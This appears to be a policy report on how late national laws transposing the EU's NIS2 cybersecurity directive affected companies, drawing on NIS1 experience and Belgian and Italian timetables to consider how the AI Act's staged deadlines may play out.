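# Late national cybersecurity laws in the EU and what they suggest for phasing in the AI Act

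## How EU rules reach a company, and what a missed deadline changes

NIS2 is the European Union's main cybersecurity law for critical sectors such as energy, health care and cloud computing. The EU adopted it in December 2022 as a directive, so it binds companies only through the laws that each of the 27 member states passes to carry it out. The states had until 17 October 2024 to pass these laws, but most missed the deadline, several by more than a year. Until their state passed its law, companies knew roughly what it would require but did not yet have to comply.

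The AI Act of 2024 is a regulation, so it binds companies directly. Companies have had to wait for it too, because its duties start in stages and the EU postponed the heaviest ones in July 2026. Late NIS2 laws may therefore help predict how companies will treat the AI Act's remaining deadlines. How much they help depends a good deal on legal mechanics, starting with who owes which duties to whom once a deadline passes.

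### Directives and regulations

A regulation applies in every member state as it stands, from the date in its text. A directive binds the states to an objective but leaves them to choose the form and methods (König and Luetgert, *Troubles with Transposition*, 2008). Each state must write the directive into national law, a step called transposition, by the deadline the directive sets.

The difference shows in the wording of the two laws. NIS2, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), ends with a one-sentence article addressing it to the member states, and most of its duties begin with some version of "Member States shall ensure that". A power company reading it would therefore find mostly instructions to its government. The AI Act ends, in the last line of *Article 113*, with the words "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States".

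Directives let governments fit a rule to their own legal systems, so the rules differ between countries. NIS2 sets only a minimum, and a state may demand more, which is usually called gold-plating. The OECD's *Better Regulation Practices across the European Union 2025* (2025) found that few EU governments systematically assess what their additions cost citizens and businesses. A company with sites in six countries may face six versions of NIS2, each starting on a different date.

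Regulations also require some action from member states. Under the AI Act, each state has to name supervisory authorities and set penalties. If a state is late, the duty still binds companies, but nobody in that country has the power to check compliance. This is a milder problem than having no duty at all, though the two may look similar to a company's finance director.

### What NIS2 asks of companies

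Two annexes list the eighteen sectors. Annex I has eleven of "high criticality": energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, IT services for businesses, public administration and space. Annex II adds post and couriers, waste management, chemicals, food, several kinds of manufacturing (including medical devices, electronics, machinery and vehicles), online platforms and research organisations.

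In those sectors, NIS2 generally covers medium-sized and larger companies. The EU's standard definition of these is roughly 50 or more employees, or turnover and balance sheet both above €10 million. NIS2 also covers some companies regardless of size, such as telecoms operators, firms that run the internet's domain name system, and a country's only provider of a service essential to society.

NIS2 also sorts companies into "essential" and "important" entities, which have the same security and reporting duties. Most essential entities are large companies in Annex I sectors. The competent authority (the national supervisor) can inspect them without any sign of a breach, but it acts against an important entity only once it has evidence or some indication of one.

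Article 21 contains the security duties. Companies must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures, and these must cover at least ten areas:

- risk analysis and security policies
- incident handling
- backups, disaster recovery and crisis management
- the security of suppliers
- security in buying, developing and maintaining systems
- checks on whether the measures work
- basic cyber hygiene and training
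- cryptography
- staff security, access control and asset management
- multi-factor authentication and secure communications, where appropriate

Whether a measure is proportionate depends on the company's size and exposure, the cost, the state of the art, and how likely and how severe an incident would be, so the law's text sets no fixed threshold for compliance. For cloud providers, data centres and certain other digital businesses, the European Parliament and Council told the Commission to issue detailed technical requirements by 17 October 2024. For companies such as hospitals and chemicals plants, the Commission was allowed, but not required, to do the same, and these companies depend more on their national law for the detail.

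The rules on incident reporting, in Article 23, are much more exact. A company must report any significant incident to the national computer security incident response team or the competent authority. An incident is significant if it has caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the company, or considerable damage to other people. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, the company must send an early warning that states, where relevant, whether it suspects a malicious act or cross-border effects. Within 72 hours, it must send a fuller notification with a first assessment of severity and impact. A final report on the likely cause and the company's countermeasures is due within one month of that notification.

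Article 20 requires a company's management body to approve the security measures, oversee them and take training. It also requires states to make it possible to hold that body liable if the company breaches Article 21. If an essential entity ignores an authority's deadline to fix problems, the authority can seek a temporary ban on the entity's chief executive exercising managerial functions.

The directive requires each state to set a maximum fine for essential entities of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For important entities, the figures are €7 million and 1.4%.

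States had to apply these rules from 18 October 2024 and draw up a list of covered companies by 17 April 2025. To build the list, they had to require companies to submit their names, contact details, internet address ranges and sectors. A company that registers learns at least which authority will deal with it.

### What binds a company in the gap period

The gap period runs from the EU deadline to the day an authority can enforce a duty against a company in its country. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, settled the main legal point about this period in 1986, long before NIS2, when it held that "a directive may not of itself impose obligations on an individual". Private companies count as individuals for this purpose. The case concerned Helen Marshall, a dietician whom an English health authority had dismissed at an age when a man could have stayed on. The Court let her rely on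 an equal-treatment directive because her employer was an arm of the state.

The rule also applies to prosecutors. In *Criminal Proceedings Against Kolpinghuis Nijmegen Bv* (1987), the Dutch authorities had charged a café company with selling carbonated tap water as mineral water, relying on a directive that the Netherlands had not transposed in time. The Court held that a state that misses the deadline cannot rely on the directive against individuals or companies.

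Customers and competitors cannot enforce an untransposed directive against a company either. Paola Faccini Dori signed up for an English correspondence course in Milan, then tried to cancel. A consumer directive would have allowed this, but Italy had not transposed it, and the Court of Justice (1994) held that she could not use it against the seller. The Court's Advocate General had urged it to drop this rule. The Court refused because the EU can impose immediate duties on individuals only where the treaties allow it to adopt regulations.

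In a state that has not yet transposed NIS2, no authority can use the directive to fine a private company, order an audit of it or take action against its chief executive. The 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents does not apply either. National courts must still interpret existing national law in line with a directive as far as they can, which might slightly extend the reach of an older security statute. But under *Criminal proceedings against Arcaro* (1996), such an interpretation cannot create or aggravate criminal liability when the state has passed no implementing law.

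A company that complies with a directive before its deadline gets little legal benefit from doing so. In a 1979 case, an Italian businessman named Ratti had labelled varnishes according to a new directive whose deadline was still some months away, and Italy prosecuted him under its own different rules. The Court of Justice held that until the deadline passed, his compliance with the directive could have no effect that a national court might take into account. Under NIS2 the risk of such a conflict is small, since the old and new security rules have similar aims. But any benefit from complying early has to come from outside the courts, for example from fewer successful attacks.

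A state can be liable for failing to transpose a directive. In *Francovich* (1991), employees of insolvent Italian firms had lost wages that a directive would have secured if Italy had transposed it. The Court held that a state must compensate people in that position if the directive was meant to give them rights, the content of those rights is clear from the directive, and the failure to transpose it caused the loss. Such claims look difficult under NIS2 because it mostly places duties on companies. A patient whose hospital suffers a cyberattack, for example, would struggle to identify a right that NIS2 was meant to give her.

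A state that transposes NIS2 late still has some cybersecurity law. NIS2 repealed its predecessor, the NIS Directive of 2016 (NIS1), from 18 October 2024, but the national laws that transposed NIS1 stay in force until national parliaments replace them. A large electricity supplier covered by one of those laws therefore kept its older duties until its state transposed NIS2, while a food producer that NIS2 had brought in for the first time had none. From the same day, NIS2 also deleted Article 19 of the EU's 2014 regulation on electronic identification, which had put security duties directly on firms that issue electronic signatures and similar services. The deletion took effect immediately in every member state, but the replacement duties in NIS2 had to wait for national law. Other EU rules on those services partly filled this gap.

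A late national law made less difference to banks, because their duties come from the Digital Operational Resilience Act instead of NIS2. That act is a regulation and has applied since January 2025.

NIS2 can also reach a company through its customers, because Article 21 requires covered companies to consider the weaknesses of each direct supplier. If a software firm in a state that missed the deadline sells to a hospital group in a state that met it, the firm's next contract may require NIS2 security measures. That contract is enforceable even if the firm's own state has not yet passed its NIS2 law.

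### Penalties fall on the states

When a state misses a transposition deadline, the Commission can open an infringement procedure. It sends a letter of formal notice, then a reasoned opinion if the reply does not satisfy it, and then it may refer the case to the Court of Justice. For NIS2, the Commission sent letters to 23 states six weeks after the deadline, giving each two months to respond and complete transposition (European Commission, *Commission calls on 23 Member States to fully transpose the NIS2 Directive*, 2024). The 23 included states that had passed part of the necessary law as well as states that had passed nothing. Only Belgium, Croatia, Italy and Lithuania received no letter. In 2026 the Commission took Ireland, France, Spain and the Netherlands to court.

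The Court can normally fine a state only in a second case, after the state has failed to comply with a first judgment. Article 260(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes an exception for states that have not notified their transposition measures. The Commission can then request a lump sum, a periodic penalty or both in the first case it brings, and the Court may not exceed the amount the Commission names. According to the OECD, in 2022 the Commission referred ten states to the Court over the EU's telecoms code and requested financial sanctions against five that had still not notified any measures.

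National treasuries pay all of that money. Companies pay none of it, whatever they have done about NIS2. The procedure changes a company's position only when it leads the national parliament to pass a law, and the company can't reliably predict when that will happen. If anything, local companies can learn from a formal notice that their government is well behind.

### How often states are late, and why

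Late transposition is common. Kaeding (2007), in *Better regulation in the European Union*, compared the deadlines of EU transport directives with the dates on which nine states published their first transposing measure. Of 367 national measures from 1995 to 2004, 47% were late. The median delay was zero, but the mean was 26 weeks because some measures were very late. About a third were more than six months overdue, and Greece transposed a directive on boatmasters' certificates almost five years late. Mean delays ranged from 3 weeks in Sweden to 42 in Italy. These figures probably understate the delays, since they count only the time to the first measure and some states need several to finish transposing a directive.

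König and Luetgert cite other counts that appear worse. In these studies, the Netherlands transposed 58% of the directives adopted between 1995 and 1998 after the deadline, and more than 75% of Italian measures came late, by two years on average. The samples and methods differ, so they are a poor basis for ranking countries, but none of the studies supports assuming that a country will transpose a directive on time.

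Researchers have two main explanations for late transposition. One is that governments weigh the political cost of a directive against the chance of punishment and put off whatever will annoy people at home. The other is that they can't transpose directives in time because deadlines are tight, directives are vague or complicated, and ministries lack staff. König and Luetgert tested factors of both kinds on 1,590 directives in fifteen states between 1986 and 2002. States were more likely to notify no national measures when member states had disagreed over the directive during EU negotiations. Delays were longer when directives were more complex, when transposition went through parliament, and in more federal and pluralist systems.

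Some delay in passing national NIS2 laws was predictable from the day the directive was adopted. NIS2 covers eighteen sectors, so it involves many ministries, and its large fines and personal liability for managers are hard to introduce without an act of parliament. In most countries, companies had good reason to expect their government to be late.

*A Systematic Literature Review on the NIS2 Directive* (Ruohonen, 2024) found 37 peer-reviewed publications that discussed the directive, none of them a practical evaluation, as one would expect so close to the transposition deadline. Evidence on how companies behaved while national laws were late therefore has to come from surveys, registration counts and the record of NIS1, which vary a lot in quality.

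### The AI Act's categories and original timetable

The AI Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. It bans some uses, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. The original text prohibited eight practices, and a ninth prohibition, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect in December 2026. Most AI systems, such as spam filters, carry no new duties. Transparency rules are meant to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake.

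High-risk AI systems carry the heaviest duties, and a system can fall into this category in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding on credit or examining visa applications. Annex I lists EU product laws, and an AI system counts as high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. The European Commission's examples include medical software, lifts and toys. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider has to manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs and documentation, arrange for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment. Companies that deploy one have lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning someone to oversee it.

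General-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and are built into many other products, have separate rules. Their providers must document the models, publish a summary of the training content and respect copyright. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a measure of total computation) is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must also evaluate it, reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

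National authorities oversee most AI systems, while the AI Office, part of the Commission, oversees general-purpose models and some AI systems. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. The maximum is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones.

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The table gives its original timetable, as set out chapter by chapter in *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024) by KAN, a German commission that deals with workplace safety and standards.

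| Original date | Duties and powers due to start | Main supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices; AI literacy for staff | National authorities |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models; rules on national authorities and on penalties | AI Office for models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including high-risk uses in Annex III and transparency; fines for model providers | National authorities; AI Office for models |
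| 2 August 2027 | High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | National authorities |

The AI Act itself scheduled some duties to start before the penalties for breaching them. The bans applied from February 2025, but the chapter on penalties applied only six months later. Providers of general-purpose models had duties from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2026. Unlike the gaps left by late national laws, these had end dates that were public in advance. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since moved the dates for the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

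### Four things a company needs to know

Before spending money to comply with either law, a company needs to know whether the law covers it, what it must do, by when, and who will check.

Suppose a food wholesaler has 80 employees and operates, in early 2025, in a state with no NIS2 law. It is large enough to be covered, but Annex II refers to food businesses in "wholesale distribution and industrial production and processing", and whether that includes a firm that only distributes depends on how the "and" is read. A national law or its guidance might settle that. The wholesaler can read the ten areas listed in Article 21, but it doesn't know what its government will require in each. The EU's deadline has passed without binding the company, and its actual deadline depends on when the national parliament passes a law. No authority can yet inspect it under NIS2, and it may not know which one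 eventually will.

A firm that sells software for sorting CVs was better placed at the time. Annex III names recruitment, so the firm could be fairly sure that the high-risk rules covered it. It could read those rules in the Act, but the harmonised standards, the European technical standards meant to turn the rules into workable specifications, did not exist yet. Many member states had not yet set up the authority that would check the firm's work. The firm also had a date to plan around, 2 August 2026, but nine days before that date the EU postponed it by sixteen months.

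## The first NIS Directive, 2016 to 2020

NIS1, the directive that NIS2 replaced, is the only case in this report that has run its full course. It entered into force in August 2016, and by the end of 2020 every member state had transposed it and the Commission had evaluated it. Of the four things a company needs to know, whether the law covered it was often the hardest to find out under NIS1.

### Two deadlines in 2018

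Member states had until 9 May 2018 to transpose NIS1. They had until 9 November 2018 to name their "operators of essential services" and report the results to the Commission. These operators were companies and public bodies in energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. In these sectors, only the named operators had to manage their security risks and report serious incidents. Online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services had separate, lighter duties and did not need to be named.

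Ten weeks after the first deadline, only 11 of the 28 member states had notified full transposition, and the Commission sent letters of formal notice to the other 17, according to EUbusiness' *July infringements package* (2018), a reprint of the Commission's announcement. EUbusiness (2019) reported that the Commission dropped several of these cases in January 2019, once the states had shown that their laws complied. By September 2019 all 28 had notified full transposition, so by their own notifications no state was more than about sixteen months late.

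States did little better at meeting the second deadline, for identifying their operators. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2019), which compares how states chose their operators, only 15 states had sent substantial data by November 2018. Nine states missed both deadlines. Czechia, Italy, Malta and Slovenia transposed the directive on time but identified their operators late, so passing a law on time did not guarantee that companies would soon hear from an authority.

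The Commission sent reminders and, in July 2019, letters of formal notice to six states. Its comparison of how states chose their operators of essential services was due in May 2019 but came out in late October because so much data was missing. Austria, Belgium, Hungary, Romania and Slovenia had not finished choosing their operators by then.

### How naming kept companies waiting

Before naming an operator, a state had to list essential services, such as electricity distribution. It then had to establish that a provider of a listed service depended on network and information systems, and that an incident would significantly disrupt the service. For this last test, most states used thresholds, such as a number of users or a market share. A company could guess much of this from the directive, but states set their own thresholds, and France had no official ones.

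In most states the authorities picked the operators, often using questionnaires. In others, companies had to check themselves against the criteria and come forward. The European Commission thought both methods should give similar results as long as the rules were explicit and transparent, which was a demanding condition in 2018. That July, more than two months after the transposition deadline, the Irish government was still working out which services qualified and had not yet notified the operators, according to The Irish Times' *State to transpose critical EU cybersecurity law ‘in coming days’*.

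Companies could be left waiting even after their country had passed its law. Austria's law dates from 29 December 2018, according to *Developments on NIS Directive in EU Member States* (2020), a table of national measures by the law firm Bird & Bird. Ten months later, Austria had still not reported its number of operators of essential services to the Commission. Slovenia had not done so either, although it had met the transposition deadline.

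Romania took longer still. It passed its law in 2018 but published its list of essential services and its thresholds only in November 2020, a few weeks after the Commission sent it a reasoned opinion. MPR Partners, a Romanian law firm, told companies that they had until 17 December to work out whether they qualified and had to register. Romania had reported 86 operators by 2019, so some companies knew earlier that they qualified. For the rest, the gap period lasted about two years longer than the date of the law suggests.

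Late states also caused problems for those that were on time. NIS1 required governments to consult each other before naming a company that provided services in several countries, but only two did so comprehensively. One reason was that states that finished early found their neighbours had not yet chosen which companies to name. Some governments also treated the names of their companies as classified and did not want to send them abroad.

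### From 20 operators to 10,897

Cyprus reported 20 operators and Finland 10,897. The average for the states with figures was 633 with Finland and about 205 without it. Finland accounted for more than two-thirds of the total because it had counted a very large number of health care providers. Country size does not easily explain the remaining differences: Portugal reported 1,250 operators, Germany 573, France 127 and the Netherlands 42. In banking, among states that named any operators, the number per million inhabitants ranged from 0.07 to 51.

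Member states set different thresholds for which companies counted as operators. For companies running the servers that direct internet traffic for domain names, the threshold was 25,000 domains in Sweden, 100,000 in Poland and 250,000 in Germany. A Polish company serving 150,000 domains would therefore have had to put security measures in place and report incidents, while a German company of the same size would have had no such duties, even if the two competed for the same customers.

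Other sectors had similar mismatches. France listed seven essential rail services, including the maintenance of rolling stock, while Italy and the Netherlands listed none. Some states counted a waterworks as an operator once it served 10,000 consumers, others only once it served 500,000. The directive let each state decide what was essential, so these governments had not necessarily broken the law. The European Commission accepted that the gaps came partly from this design.

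### What companies did and what they spent

*NIS Investments* (Drougkas, Bafoutsou and Paggio, 2020) surveyed 251 organisations for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They were spread about evenly across France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Poland, and all were already operators or digital service providers. The survey therefore left out companies still waiting for a decision on whether they were operators, and the five states slowest to choose them.

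By November 2020, two and a half years after the transposition deadline, 58.6% of the organisations had completed their NIS1 programme and another 23.1% were working on one. Most of the others either planned a programme or used the directive as a guide to good practice. More than three-quarters of the banks and energy companies had finished, compared with about a third of the organisations in drinking water and digital infrastructure, though the last two groups were small.

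Almost no companies started a NIS1 programme early enough to be ready by May 2018, although the directive's text had been public since the summer of 2016. Programmes typically took 14 to 18 months, so a company would have had to start by early 2017. Of the 225 organisations with an existing or planned programme, 3 began in 2017, 81 in 2018 and 86 in 2019. Companies may have waited because the law did not yet bind them, but they also did not know whether their government would name them. The survey counted only dedicated NIS1 programmes, so it would not have captured ordinary security work in 2017.

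| Country | Letter for late transposition, July 2018 | Started by end of 2018 | Completed by November 2020 | Found expectations unclear | Found authority's support limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Yes | 52% | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Germany | No | 45% | 71% | 31% | 18% |
| Italy | No | 37% | 64% | 37% | 28% |
| Spain | Yes | 30% | 48% | 33% | 28% |
| Poland | Yes | 20% | 43% | 37% | 32% |

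The completion figures cover all the organisations in each country, while the other percentages cover only those with a programme. Drougkas and colleagues attribute the differences in start dates to when each state transposed the directive and published its detailed requirements. Spain and Poland fit that explanation, but France had the most early starters despite being on the Commission's list of late states. A likely reason is that France already had strict cybersecurity rules in its military planning law. Consistent with this, 59% of the French organisations mentioned stronger local regulations as a challenge in implementing NIS1. With roughly 40 to 50 organisations per country, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

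The average budget for an NIS1 programme was about €175,000, and only five organisations allocated more than €1 million. These are small sums for companies of this kind. Among organisations with yearly security budgets of €10 million to €25 million, most allocated between €100,000 and €250,000 to NIS1, which is at most 2.5% of one year's security budget. About half of the organisations with a programme took on no extra staff for it. The most common purchases were tools for collecting security logs and training for employees. The survey doesn't show whether these companies already had most of the required measures or did the minimum.

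Of the organisations with a programme, 32% complained of unclear expectations and 22.7% of limited support from the national authority. A more common problem, at 52%, was that other regulations took priority. The main one was the General Data Protection Regulation, which carried far larger fines and began to apply in the same month as the deadline for putting NIS1 into national law.

Even so, 82% of organisations surveyed rated the directive's effect on their security 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, where 3 was neutral. A year later, ENISA's *NIS Investments Report 2021* (2021) covered all 27 member states, and 48.9% of organisations reported a "significant" or "very significant" impact. Because the sample and the wording had both changed, the lower figure doesn't show a decline, but it is a reason not to rely on the 82%.

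### The Commission's evaluation

The Commission published its evaluation in December 2020 as part of its *Impact Assessment Report* (2020) for NIS2. Its staff had interviewed 154 public and private entities and 117 competent authorities on visits to member states. They also drew on the 206 responses to the Commission's *Open Public Consultation on the Directive on Security of Network and Information* (2021).

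The evaluation found that NIS1 had pushed many governments to build up their cybersecurity capabilities, but it also listed six faults. The directive covered too few sectors. States differed in which companies they classed as operators and in which security measures and incident reports they required. Supervision was weak, some authorities had far fewer resources than others, and governments shared little information.

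The findings on enforcement were the most damaging. Maximum fines ranged from about €1,400 to €5 million, with a median of around €100,000, and some states used a percentage of turnover instead. The Commission knew of no penalties, although it knew of cases in which states could have imposed one. Few authorities checked systematically whether companies complied, and most did not know which digital service providers they had to supervise. Some states wanted the first report of an incident within two hours, others within 72. One state received 266 incident reports for 2019, while six received one or none. Many companies could therefore have ignored their duties at little risk, even after the gap period had formally ended.

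It is much less certain whether NIS1 made companies more secure. *Closing Workshop Consultation Results* (2020), a presentation from the study behind the review, warned that evidence of the directive's impact was limited because states had applied it only since 2018. The evaluation relied heavily on opinions instead, and these differed between groups. In the consultation, 86% of those who answered agreed that the directive's approach led to significant differences in how it was applied and hurt fair competition, but every competent authority that answered disagreed.

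The European Commission did not expect companies to fix the problem voluntarily, because customers and suppliers bear part of the cost of a cyberattack, and a company that looks only at its own losses will spend too little on security. It cited a survey of 450 respondents in which companies gave regulatory compliance as their main reason for cybersecurity spending. One survey is weak evidence, but if it is right, delaying the legal duty will also delay some of the spending.

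### What NIS2 changed and what it kept

NIS2 addressed the naming problem with its size rule, so no authority has to pick the companies once a national law is in force. Domain name companies fall under NIS2 whatever their size, so the Polish and German firms in the example above would now both have duties. Some governments had already added several of the new sectors to NIS1 on their own initiative, including data centres, waste water, food and chemicals. NIS2 also sets common reporting deadlines and minimum levels for maximum fines, which address two more of the faults.

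Other problems were harder to fix by revising the directive. National authorities still handle supervision with whatever staff their governments fund, and a higher maximum fine has no effect if the authority never uses it. Member states may also still impose stricter requirements than the directive.

Above all, NIS2 is still a directive, so each country has to pass its own law to apply it. The size rule shortened only the wait that used to follow a national law, and countries can still be late in passing one. The Commission proposed a regulation for banks in 2020, the Digital Operational Resilience Act. For the wider review of the NIS Directive, national governments had asked the Commission in June 2020 to respect their responsibility for national security, which probably made a regulation harder to propose.

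Transposition started worse for NIS2 than for NIS1, with the Commission sending letters to 23 of 27 states, compared with 17 of 28. Some of the difference is because it sent the NIS2 letters about a month sooner after the deadline. A state's record on NIS1 was a poor predictor of its record on NIS2. Belgium, Croatia and Lithuania were late with NIS1 but on time with NIS2. Of the ten current member states that had transposed NIS1 by July 2018, all except Italy received a letter over NIS2, including Germany.

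## Belgium and Italy: NIS2 laws on time, with duties in stages

Belgium and Italy are two of the four states that received no letter from the Commission in November 2024. Italy's NIS2 law took effect on 16 October 2024 and Belgium's two days later. Both governments then gave companies time to adapt. Belgian companies had to report incidents from the first day, but the larger ones have until 2027 to prove that their security is good enough. In Italy, most companies did not have to report incidents until January 2026 or have particular security measures in place until October 2026.

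### Belgium: reporting first, proof later

The Belgian law dates from 26 April 2024, so companies had almost six months to read it before it took effect. The national authority is the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (CCB). According to the CCB's *Adoption of the NIS2 Royal Decree* (2025), a decree completing the law set out how companies prove they comply. Essential entities must undergo regular assessments, which are voluntary for other companies.

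Most companies had five months to register, until 18 March 2025, according to the CCB's guidance. A Belgian company generally has to work out for itself whether the law covers it, and the CCB offers an online test to help. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide by law firms, notes that the CCB applies the duties to the whole of a covered company, not just the business unit that provides the regulated service.

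To prove compliance, a company can choose between three routes. The most popular is CyberFundamentals, or CyFun, the CCB's own framework of security measures. Nobody has to use it, but Chambers reports that companies that do so benefit from a presumption that they comply with NIS2. It has four levels:

- Small, which is entry-level guidance
- Basic, which an independent assessor verifies
- Important, which an independent assessor also verifies
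- Essential, which requires full certification by an accredited body that the CCB has authorised

The second route is certification under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. The third is an inspection by the CCB itself.

Companies classed as "essential entities" under the law normally have to reach the CyFun security level that is also called "Essential". They can aim for a lower level if their risk analysis justifies it.

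Essential entities have two main deadlines. The CCB's *NIS2* (2026), a notice published two days before the first, lists what each company had to send in. *Belgian cybersecurity authority outlines NIS2 assessment requirements for essential entities*, by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, summarises a CCB communication on the requirements for the second.

| Route | By 18 April 2026 | By 18 April 2027 |
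|---|---|---|
| CyFun | Basic or Important verification, either finished or under way, or a signed agreement with an accredited assessor | Measures equivalent to the Essential level |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Scope of the certificate, list of the controls that apply, latest internal audit report | Full certification, with measures equivalent to the Essential level |
| CCB inspection | Self-assessment, supporting documents and a request for an inspection | Measures equivalent to the Essential level |

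A hospital group could meet the first deadline with a signed contract, before any assessor had looked at its systems. The deadline may have been this easy to meet because there were too few assessors to check every essential entity in eighteen months, though the CCB did not say so. It did warn that late or incomplete files could lead to fines.

The second deadline is stricter but still allows some delay. A company that misses the Essential level in April 2027 may have to submit a remediation plan that shows it has already reached the Important level and will reach Essential by 18 April 2028. Some of Belgium's most critical companies could therefore take three and a half years after the law took effect to reach the level the CCB wants.

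### Italy: a notice to each company, then two deadlines

Italy transposed NIS2 through a legislative decree of 4 September 2024. Companies that thought it covered them had to register with the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) by 28 February 2025. Those that had completed the first step by then had until 10 March to finish. LineaEDP's *Proroga per registrarsi al NIS* reports that ACN compared this to letting people vote if they enter the polling station before it closes.

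ACN then checked the registrations, and in April 2025 it began notifying companies whether they were on its list. Under Article 3 of ACN's *Determinazione del Direttore Generale dell'Agenzia per la cybersicurezza nazionale*, which ACN reissued in December 2025, a company must report significant incidents starting nine months after it receives this notice and have the baseline security measures in place eighteen months after it receives the notice.

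ACN first adopted the baseline requirements in April 2025, the same month it sent the notices. By the end of that month, a listed company could know that the law covered it, what it had to do, by when, and who would check. Companies in most other member states could not yet know all of this.

Companies that joined the list in 2026 have fixed dates instead, which ACN set in another *Determinazione* (2026).

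| Step | Companies listed in 2025 | Companies first listed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Registration closes | 28 February 2025 | 28 February 2026 |
| ACN sends the notice | April 2025 | 13 and 14 April 2026 |
| Incident reporting starts | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Baseline measures due | October 2026 | 31 July 2027 |

The newcomers got less time, about eight and a half months for reporting and fifteen and a half for security measures. But they had finished requirements from the start, while the first group worked from a text that ACN replaced halfway through.

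Operators that already had duties under NIS1 got less leeway. ACN's *Relazione annuale al Parlamento 2025* (2026), its annual report to parliament, explains that they had to keep their existing security measures on the systems behind their essential services. The new reporting duty took effect for those systems on 30 April 2025, almost nine months before the general start date. Large telecoms operators had a similar arrangement. The long wait therefore applied mainly to companies and systems that the older rules had not covered.

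Even this explicit timetable caused some confusion. A local news article, Savonanews' *NIS2, dal 31 ottobre la sicurezza informatica va anche dimostrata* (2026), gave 31 October 2026 as the date for the security measures, but under ACN's text, a company notified in mid-April 2025 had only until mid-October 2026.

### One cheese maker's timetable

Suppose a cheese maker near Parma has 120 employees and had no duties under NIS1. As a medium-sized food producer, it is an important entity. It registers in February 2025 and receives its notice in mid-April.

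Its first new task, due by July 2025, is to confirm administrative details such as its contacts and board members. It then has until January 2026 to prepare for incident reporting. Under ACN's rules, an important entity must report three types of incident: a leak of data to outsiders, a loss of data integrity with effects outside the company, and a service falling below the level the company has set for itself. Essential entities must also report unauthorised access to their data.

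The third type depends on the company's expected service levels, which it sets as part of its security measures. Those measures were not due until October 2026, so the company probably needed to do that part of the work early to know in January which outages it had to report.

In the spring of 2026, ACN added two more tasks, which the law firm ADVANT Nctm summarised in *NIS2* (2026). Companies had to list their relevant suppliers, and to list and categorise their own activities and services. The model for the second task has ten areas, each with a default rating for how much harm a security breach would do. Production is "medium", marketing is "minimal", and monitoring and control systems are "high". The cheese maker could change a rating if it gave reasons.

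By October 2026 it needed to have 37 security measures in place, which ACN breaks down into 87 requirements. A larger company classed as essential had to put 43 measures in place, covering 116 requirements. These are baseline measures. According to *Nis2* (2026), a slide presentation on the decree, ACN planned to define longer-term measures by the end of 2026, with the first deadlines at the end of 2027. Activities with higher ratings will need stricter measures.

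An inspector is unlikely to visit the cheese maker soon. *NIS* (2026), ACN's FAQ, confirms that Italy keeps the directive's limit on inspecting important entities. ACN's published plan also schedules the main build-up of supervision for January 2027 and later.

A similar firm in Belgium would have had to start reporting incidents fifteen months earlier. But as an important entity it would not have faced a compulsory assessment, so the April 2026 deadline would not have applied to it.

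### Who registered, and when

In Belgium, 1,224 organisations had registered by 19 February 2025, a month before the deadline, according to *NIS2 bringt Unternehmen in Bewegung* (news.belgium.be, 2025), a government press release. The English version (news.belgium.be, 2025) adds that more than half of the organisations covered had yet to register. On the day of the deadline, a CCB headline put the number of organisations from critical sectors at 2,410. By November the total was 4,000, with 1,500 essential and 2,500 important entities, according to the CCB's *One year of NIS2 in Belgium* (2025).

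If these counts are comparable, about 30% of the November total had registered at least a month before the deadline, another 30% registered in the final month, and 40% registered late. Some of the late companies may have only recently come under the law. Still, most companies waited until the last month or later, even though Belgium had a law on time, a fixed date and an online form.

The CCB described the 4,000 as the "vast majority" of organisations covered, but said a few sectors were behind. Solutions Magazine's *Belgium, a European model according to ANSSI. A “source of inspiration* (2025) reported the higher figure of 7,380 registrations and called it a great success. But any organisation can use the Belgian portal, so that figure includes many that NIS2 does not cover.

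In Italy, by contrast, too many companies came forward. ACN received over 30,000 self-declarations in the first round and put about 21,800 organisations on its list, so more than a quarter of the declarations did not lead to a listing. In a country where the authority does not check declarations, some of these companies might have spent money on duties they did not have.

About 1,600 companies asked ACN to exempt them because the size rule affected them disproportionately, and ACN granted 31% of the requests. Neither country's total shows how many companies should have registered but didn't.

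### Incident reports went up in Belgium

Belgian incident reports are the best evidence that an early duty changed behaviour. The CCB received 116 reports in the last quarter of 2024, compared with 74 a year earlier. From the time the law took effect to mid-March 2025, it received 226, or about 45 a month, 80% more than before.

Miguel De Bruycker, who heads the CCB, attributed this to better reporting, not more attacks. In the March release on news.belgium.be (2025), he said that organisations previously did not know where to report or did not think it necessary. He also noted that the number of significant reports had not increased. NIS2 requires companies to report only significant incidents, so many of the extra reports may have been voluntary, which makes the result harder to interpret.

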